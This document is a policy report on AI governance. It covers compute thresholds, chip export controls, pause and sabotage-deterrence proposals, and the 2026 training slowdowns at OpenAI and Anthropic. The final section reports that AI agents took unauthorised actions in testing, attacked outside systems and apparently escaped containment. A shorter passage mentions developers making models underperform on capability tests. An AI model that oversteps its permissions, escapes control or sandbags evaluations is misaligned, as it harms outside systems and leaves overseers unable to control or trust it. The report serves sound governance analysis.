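Delay also helps because defenders can use the time. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people working on defence, who could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Ordinary precautions matter too. The National Cyber Security Centre said the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

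Open-weight models are a hard case for rival clauses. If one became as capable as the models of A, B and C and had no working safeguards, the 5-point rule would let all three companies drop to 5%. Under OpenAI's clause, the main remaining protection would be the condition about overall risk. If most attackers could switch easily to the open-weight model and do as well with it, OpenAI could argue that its safeguards no longer achieved much. But if forcing attackers to switch still prevented 70% of the harm, as in the first example, weakening the safeguards would clearly increase the overall risk, and OpenAI would have to keep them.

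## Computing thresholds and the behaviour they provoke

To use a rival clause, a company has to judge how well a competitor protects its models. Compute thresholds avoid that problem because the law sets the same line for every developer it covers. A threshold can still stop working if the technology changes or if companies change what they do to stay below it.

### How to count a training run

Regulators measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula that works for many large language models: *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*. *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per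 parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust it.

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

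A developer can also estimate how much computing it used by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip at half its top speed come to about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. A cloud company could make this estimate without seeing the model.

Developers must also count the computation behind private training data. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation used to write all 100 counts. Failed experiments don't count. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith may have used 10.4 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold.

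*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains why computation appeals to regulators as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without learning trade secrets. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and they cost more, so a high threshold spares small companies. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations at tens of millions of euros. Erben and colleagues consider computation the best measure available before a model's release, though they find its link to capability has weakened.

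### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | Has the number changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The European Commission | Not in the text of 27 July 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | The legislature, after yearly reports from a state office | No, but legislators removed other tests in March 2026 |
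| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ | The Commerce Department | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who neglect them. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

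The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold that counts the computing used for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds to an earlier model. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same threshold and revenue test, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

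New York's original definition covered models made by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) if the developer spent at least $5 million on the process, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It covered other models only if they exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says legislators removed the distillation rule, which had widened the definition, and the cost test, which had narrowed it.

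The Commission has had the power to revise its computing threshold since the AI Act came into force in 2024. The Act's recitals (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) call it an "initial threshold". France and Germany pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold. But the Commission had still not committed to a change in April, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months.

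### Drift

A legislator who sets a computing threshold assumes that a given amount of computation will keep producing about the same capability, and that companies will keep using it in the same way. Either assumption can fail even if no company tries to avoid the law. For example, researchers would find better algorithms even without a threshold, because these save money. This report calls such changes drift, and calls changes that companies make because of the threshold reactions. The two can look identical from outside, but they need different remedies. A regulator can correct for drift by updating the number, but companies may react to the new number too.

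*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from models published between 2012 and 2023, that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The table applies those rates to a model that needed exactly 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act.

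| Computation needed halves every | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²² | 17 months |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 27 months |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 47 months |

At the central rate, a developer in December 2026 could match that model with less than a twentieth of the computation. California's higher threshold would become outdated at the same rate. A capability that needed 10²⁶ operations when the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need 10²⁵ by the end of 2027.

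These figures probably overstate the drift for small models. The central estimate of 4.4 × 10²³ operations is within the range the Commission calculated for models with only about one to four billion parameters, and it would be surprising if such models could do everything a leading model did in 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains it could account for came from one architectural change, which helps large training runs much more than small ones. It concludes that progress for small models has been far slower than researchers had assumed.

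More models also cross the threshold over time, because companies spend more on training every year. By June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations. Whether that is a fault depends on the threshold's purpose. If legislators want to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, they should lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If they want to single out the most advanced models, they should raise it as spending grows. Erben and colleagues recommend the second purpose and suggest aiming for the top 10 to 20 models. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which also favours raising the threshold, as France and Germany wanted. But with a higher threshold, more models as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023 would go unregulated.

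### Ways around a training threshold

Distillation lets a developer transfer much of what a large model has learned to a smaller one without repeating the large model's training. The Commission does not count the computation used for that training towards the smaller model's total. Suppose a company uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 to write two trillion private tokens, then trains a 40-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations and training the small model about 0.5 × 10²⁴. The total is a fifth of the EU threshold, even though the large model is well above it. The small model would usually be less capable than the large one, but it could still be dangerous if the large model was far more capable than a typical model at the threshold.

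Fine-tuning takes even less compute, usually under 1% of that used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California adds this to the original model's total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by treating the modified version as new.

A company can also use more computation when the model answers questions instead of during training, for example by having it write out long chains of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the main threshold rules covers this, and suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation on each answer. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens, so the 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations saved would be enough for 100 attempts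 at each of about five billion questions. A popular chatbot would eventually use that many, but an attacker with a few hundred hard problems would use only a tiny fraction of them.

Companies have commercial reasons to do all of this, because small models are cheaper to run and longer reasoning improves answers that customers pay for. Most of the shift would therefore probably have happened, and weakened the thresholds, even if no company had wanted to avoid them.

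If regulators limited the size of unmonitored computing clusters, as some proposed treaties would, splitting a training run across several sites would be a clearer case of developers reacting to the limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. If developers learned to train across many small clusters, regulators could restrict the clusters' memory, lower the size limit or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But the smaller the permitted cluster, the more ordinary computer users inspectors would have to monitor.

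### Looking for companies just below the line

Economists look for reactions to a legal threshold by checking whether firms bunch just below it. Many French labour regulations apply once a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just under that size.

Nobody appears to have shown the same for AI training. Convincing evidence would be a cluster of models between, say, 7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations that appeared only after the EU chose its threshold and was missing among developers who don't sell in Europe. Few companies train models that large, and most no longer publish how much computation they used. Of the reasoning-model developers that Erben and colleagues considered, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information. The 30% margin of error would also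 make any cluster close to the threshold harder to detect.

There is not much reason to expect bunching yet. A company that spends tens or hundreds of millions on a model would have to give up a lot of capability to avoid duties that consist largely of testing and reporting, and the largest developers already do much of that work voluntarily. OpenAI, for instance, uses the legal thresholds to decide which models its compliance policy covers, but its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them. Another response is to seek a higher threshold, as the French and German campaign did in the EU. Bunching would become more likely if crossing a threshold meant a ban or a long delay.

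### Chips designed to fit the rules

American export controls on chips provide much better evidence of how people react to thresholds, because the rules are strict and the chips' specifications are public. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling China any chip that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 GB/s.

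Nvidia needed to get under only one of the two limits. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s, and said the chip met the government's test. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a similar version of the faster H100.

| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Links between chips | Memory speed | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Licence required from October 2022 |
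| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | Licence required from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a test of performance per square millimetre, which made it harder to get round the rule with many smaller chips, and a lower band of restrictions that started at a score of 2,400 for most large chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, or 1.3% below the lower threshold. Nobody has found this kind of bunching just below a threshold among AI models.

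Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit to let China do AI, she would control the new chip the next day. But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. The chip was slow at training but had faster memory than the H100, which made it good at running trained models. The limit on processing speed became less effective as developers began to use more computation for long chains of reasoning.

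American policy then loosened. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the April decision, but in July it said the government had promised to grant licences. In August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a 25% share. A rule issued in January 2026 lets officials consider licences for chips that score below 21,000, subject to conditions that include testing in the United States and a limit on volume. The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20.

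### How Chinese developers responded

Some Chinese buyers obtained restricted chips illegally, but people outside the trade know little about how many. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Others used chips abroad, because the controls covered exports of hardware but let companies rent computing power in other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train models on Nvidia chips in a local data centre and bring the results home.

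China also built more of its own chips. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer, but the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some of this effort predates the 2022 rules. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 chip in 2019, and the Chinese government had been promoting domestic chips for years before that. The controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy domestic chips.

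DeepSeek's response is the best documented. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which it could buy legally before the 2023 revision. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. For 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours, which at two dollars an hour would cost about $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. The reported chip-hours are consistent with the operations estimate if the chips ran at about a third of their top speed for 16-bit numbers.

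Some of DeepSeek's savings came from improvements that any developer would want. Others were responses to the limit that Nvidia had designed around. The H800's processors were as fast as the H100's but its links were slower, so DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication, scheduled calculations to run while data was moving, and restricted how many groups of chips each token could be sent to. They described these choices as ways of coping with the slower links. An estimate of the controls' effect that assumed training methods would stay the same would have missed these adaptations.

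### Did the controls slow China?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that the policy had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia had lost sales, which gave him an interest in criticising the controls, but others make a similar case. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models have made controlling access to chips partly obsolete as a way to govern AI. On this view, America gave up revenue and influence while Chinese developers learned to manage with less computing power.

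The opposing view relies partly on what Chinese developers have said. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's efficient methods don't remove the disadvantage, because it publishes them and an American company with ten times as many chips can use them too. Chinese companies also bought H800s freely for months before the 2023 rules, so a model trained on those chips in 2024 is weak evidence of how well the rules worked.

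The controls almost certainly left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have had. Smuggling, rented chips and Huawei's production replaced only part of what Nvidia would have sold, and the replacements were often slower or harder to use. The effect on Chinese models is much less clear, since nobody knows how hard DeepSeek would have worked on efficiency with unlimited chips. The controls did not stop China from competing. In September 2026 Scott Bessent was still citing China as the reason America could not pause, and Beijing was still objecting to the controls.

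For a year, the 2022 rule only slowed the links between Nvidia's best processors in China. A government that judged the rule by the chips then on sale would have expected it to cut China off from those processors. The 2023 revision had a larger effect because it removed the easiest way to comply, which was to change only one feature of a chip.

### Rules written with a reaction in mind

The same weakness appears in AI laws that combine tests with "and". California's abandoned 2024 bill covered a new model only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million (California Assembly, *SB 1047*), so a developer could escape by staying within either limit. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from companies that exceed both the computing threshold and $500 million in revenue, so a new laboratory with billions in investment but little revenue would avoid that duty. Tests joined by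 "or", as in the EU's rules, are harder to avoid. The Commission can still classify a model below 10²⁵ operations by its capabilities, but this means companies can't be sure in advance which rules apply to them.

An agency can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the threshold from 2027, whereas SB 53 only requires officials to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. They must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. But an agency that can revise a threshold may not do so. The Commerce Department changed its chip rule after a year, while the Commission left its threshold unchanged for more than two. Frequent revision also has a drawback, because a company that expects a change may rush to train or buy chips beforehand.

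Regulators could instead test what models can do. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose combining several benchmark results into one score and comparing it with a reference model's score. Experts would update the method every six months. This would identify capable models regardless of how much compute was used to train them, including distilled models and models that reason for a long time. Developers could respond to this measure too, by making a model underperform on the tests, and the proposal includes precautions against this. Capability tests also take place after much of the training, so they can't warn anyone before the model exists.

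Computation is therefore still useful for deciding which models to examine first. A GovAI paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommends using it to trigger notification and testing, then choosing a model's safeguards based on the test results. A developer would then gain less by staying just below the threshold, because crossing it would lead to testing but not automatically to restrictions.

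Regulators could also watch how people use models after release. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling this use and found that companies already use the technology behind 15 of them. For example, cloud companies could check who their customers are and keep records of heavy use. Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a state that runs its own models and wants to evade the rules.

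## Pause proposals and what they say about those who refuse

A compute threshold binds only developers a government can reach. Campaigners for a pause want to stop everyone, so they have to decide what should happen to a company or country that refuses.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause. The letter also didn't say which governments should act, what to do about a country that refused, or whether a willing laboratory should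 stop first or wait for the others.

No laboratory paused. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Anthropic and Meta released new models in July. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that month. OpenAI, the only developer the signatories named, came closest to doing what they asked. Sam Altman said in April that it wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. But he was correcting a claim in an earlier draft of the letter and gave no sign that OpenAI had changed its plans, so the delay probably wasn't a response to the letter.

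Governments didn't impose a moratorium either. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) welcomed a stronger draft of the EU's AI law and hearings in the US Congress, but in it Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, complained that no new laws had passed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected it to stop executives, and that they hadn't stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Because nobody paused, this episode can't show us how rivals respond when one laboratory pauses.

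In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a more modest letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Unlike the 2023 signatories, who wanted a pause first and hoped laboratories would use it to coordinate, the employees wanted the means of coordination first and left open whether anyone should slow down.

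### Catching up and stored computation

Critics objected in 2023 that other countries would catch up while the leading laboratories paused. The Future of Life Institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would win by building a system they couldn't control. It also believed that the laboratories would like to pause but felt competitive pressure not to, and that a joint commitment would relieve this pressure. Whether six months is too short to catch up depends on how far ahead the leaders are, which can change.

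Another objection is that a pause could end with a sudden jump in capabilities. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the pause, so developers could train much more capable models once it ended. They would skip the intermediate models, which might have revealed problems early enough to manage them. People often call this stored capacity a compute overhang.

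The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms were adding roughly another threefold gain a year. Together, these trends would amount to a factor of between three and four over six months, and about 250,000 over five years even at the lower rate. Neither trend would be likely to last five years if nobody could train large models, but companies would still buy chips to run existing models.

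Developers who build up computing power during a pause wouldn't necessarily end up ahead of where they would have been without one, but they could catch up to that point in one step. Such a jump is a minor problem for a six-month pause and a serious one for a pause of many years, unless the pause also covers chips and research.

### A treaty that plans for refusal

By late 2025 the Future of Life Institute was calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out how such a ban could work. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months,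 a period the Future of Life Institute had called too short in 2023. If China paused too, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop everyone else as well.

Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold and less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run would be impractical on a cluster small enough to go unmonitored.

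Better algorithms would undermine these limits. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the coalition would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters at the same rate, and after three years even a single H100 would exceed it. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. The coalition's council could also cap yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile chips, withdraw and race ahead.

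The plan works only if members can see four things.

| What members must see | How they would look | How hard Scher and colleagues expect it to be |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections | Easy for a site with 100,000 H100s, unclear for 1,000, possibly quite difficult below 100 |
| New chips | Monitoring of the few factories that make them | Quite feasible |
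| What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site, and later, devices built into chips | Much easier for training than for the use of existing models. Secure devices may take two to five years to develop |
| Banned research | Interviews, embedded auditors, whistleblowers | Intelligence agencies would probably notice large projects but could miss small ones |

Members must also be willing to act on what they see. They would have to stop their own companies, admit foreign inspectors and refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, who could still rent monitored ones. Against a country that kept working towards superintelligence, Scher and colleagues would start with measures such as sanctions, then allow sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but only after handing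 over or disabling its large clusters, and the others could still attack it if it worked towards superintelligence.

Enforcement would be weakest against the two leaders, the United States and China. They would be the council's only members at first, and inspecting a suspected secret site requires the whole council's consent, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also stop the council from ruling against it. The other would have to rely on its own spies and on a clause that lets any member act on credible evidence, so the treaty would depend largely on the threat of sabotage to keep the two countries in compliance.

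Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In August 2025 they assumed that people could safely go on running existing models, because those models couldn't do much to advance AI research. They warned that controls would have to become more invasive once models could. Anthropic's November 2026 filing on automated research suggests that this point is close, so an agreement signed now would probably have to restrict how members use their models as well as how they train them.

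### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The three authors also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first, because its supporters make the fixed-rival assumption that China would not respond. They expect other states to sabotage such a project before it succeeded, because the state that built superintelligence could dominate the rest, or could lose control of it, which might kill everyone.

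Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how a state could escalate its response to a rival's bid for AI dominance. It would begin with spying, then secretly tamper with training runs, then openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons. Further steps would be physical attacks and threats to targets unconnected with AI. A government that expects these responses has less reason to make such a bid. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it is already the default and needs no treaty.

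Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states hold back only because they expect rivals to sabotage their AI projects otherwise, so they don't have to trust each other. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that each side must be able to see enough of the other's work and sabotage it.

Seeing enough of a rival's AI work may be the hardest part. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that AI is taking over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Progress from automated research to superintelligence might also be too quick for anyone to respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI considers this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

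Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts leave months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that inspections could later support earlier red lines. This answers the worry about speed better than the worry about small steps. Even with access to private data, METR didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its own research threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

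Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line: a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can deter too. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example shows that a state can be vague about how much damage it will tolerate. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, so the example doesn't help with an event that outsiders may not notice.

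Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. MIRI points out that developers can restart training from a saved copy, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Suppose a state values success at 100 times the project's cost, would certainly succeed if left alone, and risks only that cost. It will go ahead unless sabotage works more than 99% of the time. To deter such a state, others would have to threaten much more than its data centres, which makes war more likely. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

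Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats are useful even if they don't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend resources protecting itself and might choose less dangerous methods. This is a weaker claim than saying that threats deter rivals, though delaying a rival could still be valuable.

Rehman and colleagues also fear that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, and consider it implausible to secure AI models against a superpower's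 spies. Their position conflicts with the level of security Anthropic recommends for the industry.

### Which objections apply only to pausing alone

| | 2023 letter | MIRI draft | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must move first? | All leading laboratories together, or else governments | The United States and China together | Nobody has to pause first, but each state must be ready to sabotage |
| What happens to a defector? | Unspecified, apart from a government moratorium | It loses access to chips, then faces sanctions and possibly attack | Other states sabotage its project, with increasing force |
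| How quickly would others notice? | Unspecified | Days or weeks for a large data centre, perhaps never for a small research project | It depends on spying, at least until states agree to inspections |
| What ends the pause? | The passing of at least six months | Evidence that superintelligence can be built safely, which may take decades | A gradual move to verified agreements, after some years |

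The catch-up objection applies fully to a company or country that pauses alone, partly to a group that leaves out a capable developer, and not at all to a pause that everyone keeps. Scott Bessent's argument about China therefore doesn't apply to MIRI's draft, under which the United States and China would stop together. Neither does the fear of losing customers, staff and investors to a rival that carries on.

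Someone who opposes a joint pause has to argue instead that members would cheat undetected, or that governments wouldn't punish them for cheating. Stored computation is also a problem for joint pauses, because every member's chips and algorithms improve while it waits. Enforcement also brings a risk of war and closer state surveillance of researchers and computing, which a company pausing alone would not. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but think that a race to superintelligence is more likely to end in tyranny.

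## The training slowdowns of 2026 and the answers they drew

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their training without waiting for a rival to do the same. No laboratory acted on the 2023 letter, so these slowdowns are a better chance to see how others respond when a frontier developer slows its training.

### What stopped, and when rivals could know

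The summer's pauses followed incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during testing, including attacks on outside computer systems. In response to the July incident, OpenAI paused every research run in which its frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The pause was probably over by then, since Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates it to late July. If he is right, a rival that relied on public announcements could not have responded during the pause. It could still have responded to the hold on OpenAI's largest run, or to OpenAI's 7 August decision to slow work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing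 cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the Astra decision might be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber dangers.

OpenAI stopped again, more broadly, after another escape on 20 September. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for self-improving AI, said it had stopped running its most capable models altogether. The public learned of the halt on 25 September. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), training and internal use resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, alongside an account of its new security measures, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A rival that wanted to match the halt would have heard about it six days before it ended, without knowing how long it would last, and would not have learned that it was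 over until three weeks after it ended.

In mid-August, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models. But on 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had slowed some of its work after incidents of its own. It had paused training in some environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened their isolation. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned pretraining researchers to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing new features.

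On 30 November, Amodei revealed another slowdown at Anthropic, which no incident had prompted. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

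| What the company stopped | When | When the public learned | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, probably from late July | 18 August | To secure its research environments and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | 18 August | To gather more evidence of alignment |
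| Anthropic: training in some environments | Summer | 1 September | To install monitoring and strengthen isolation |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 25 September | To close a gap in its network controls |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January at the earliest | 30 November | To improve alignment and protect the weights |

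Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over China. OpenAI's two halts total 25 days.

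People who welcomed these pauses disagreed about what would make them useful. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that laboratories should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than set fixed delays, Axios reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Toner's approach suits a company repairing its own systems, since nobody knows in advance how long repairs will take. But rivals can't easily match a pause with no end date, which is a reason to prefer Adler's approach if the aim is for others to follow.

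### Inspection first, speed later

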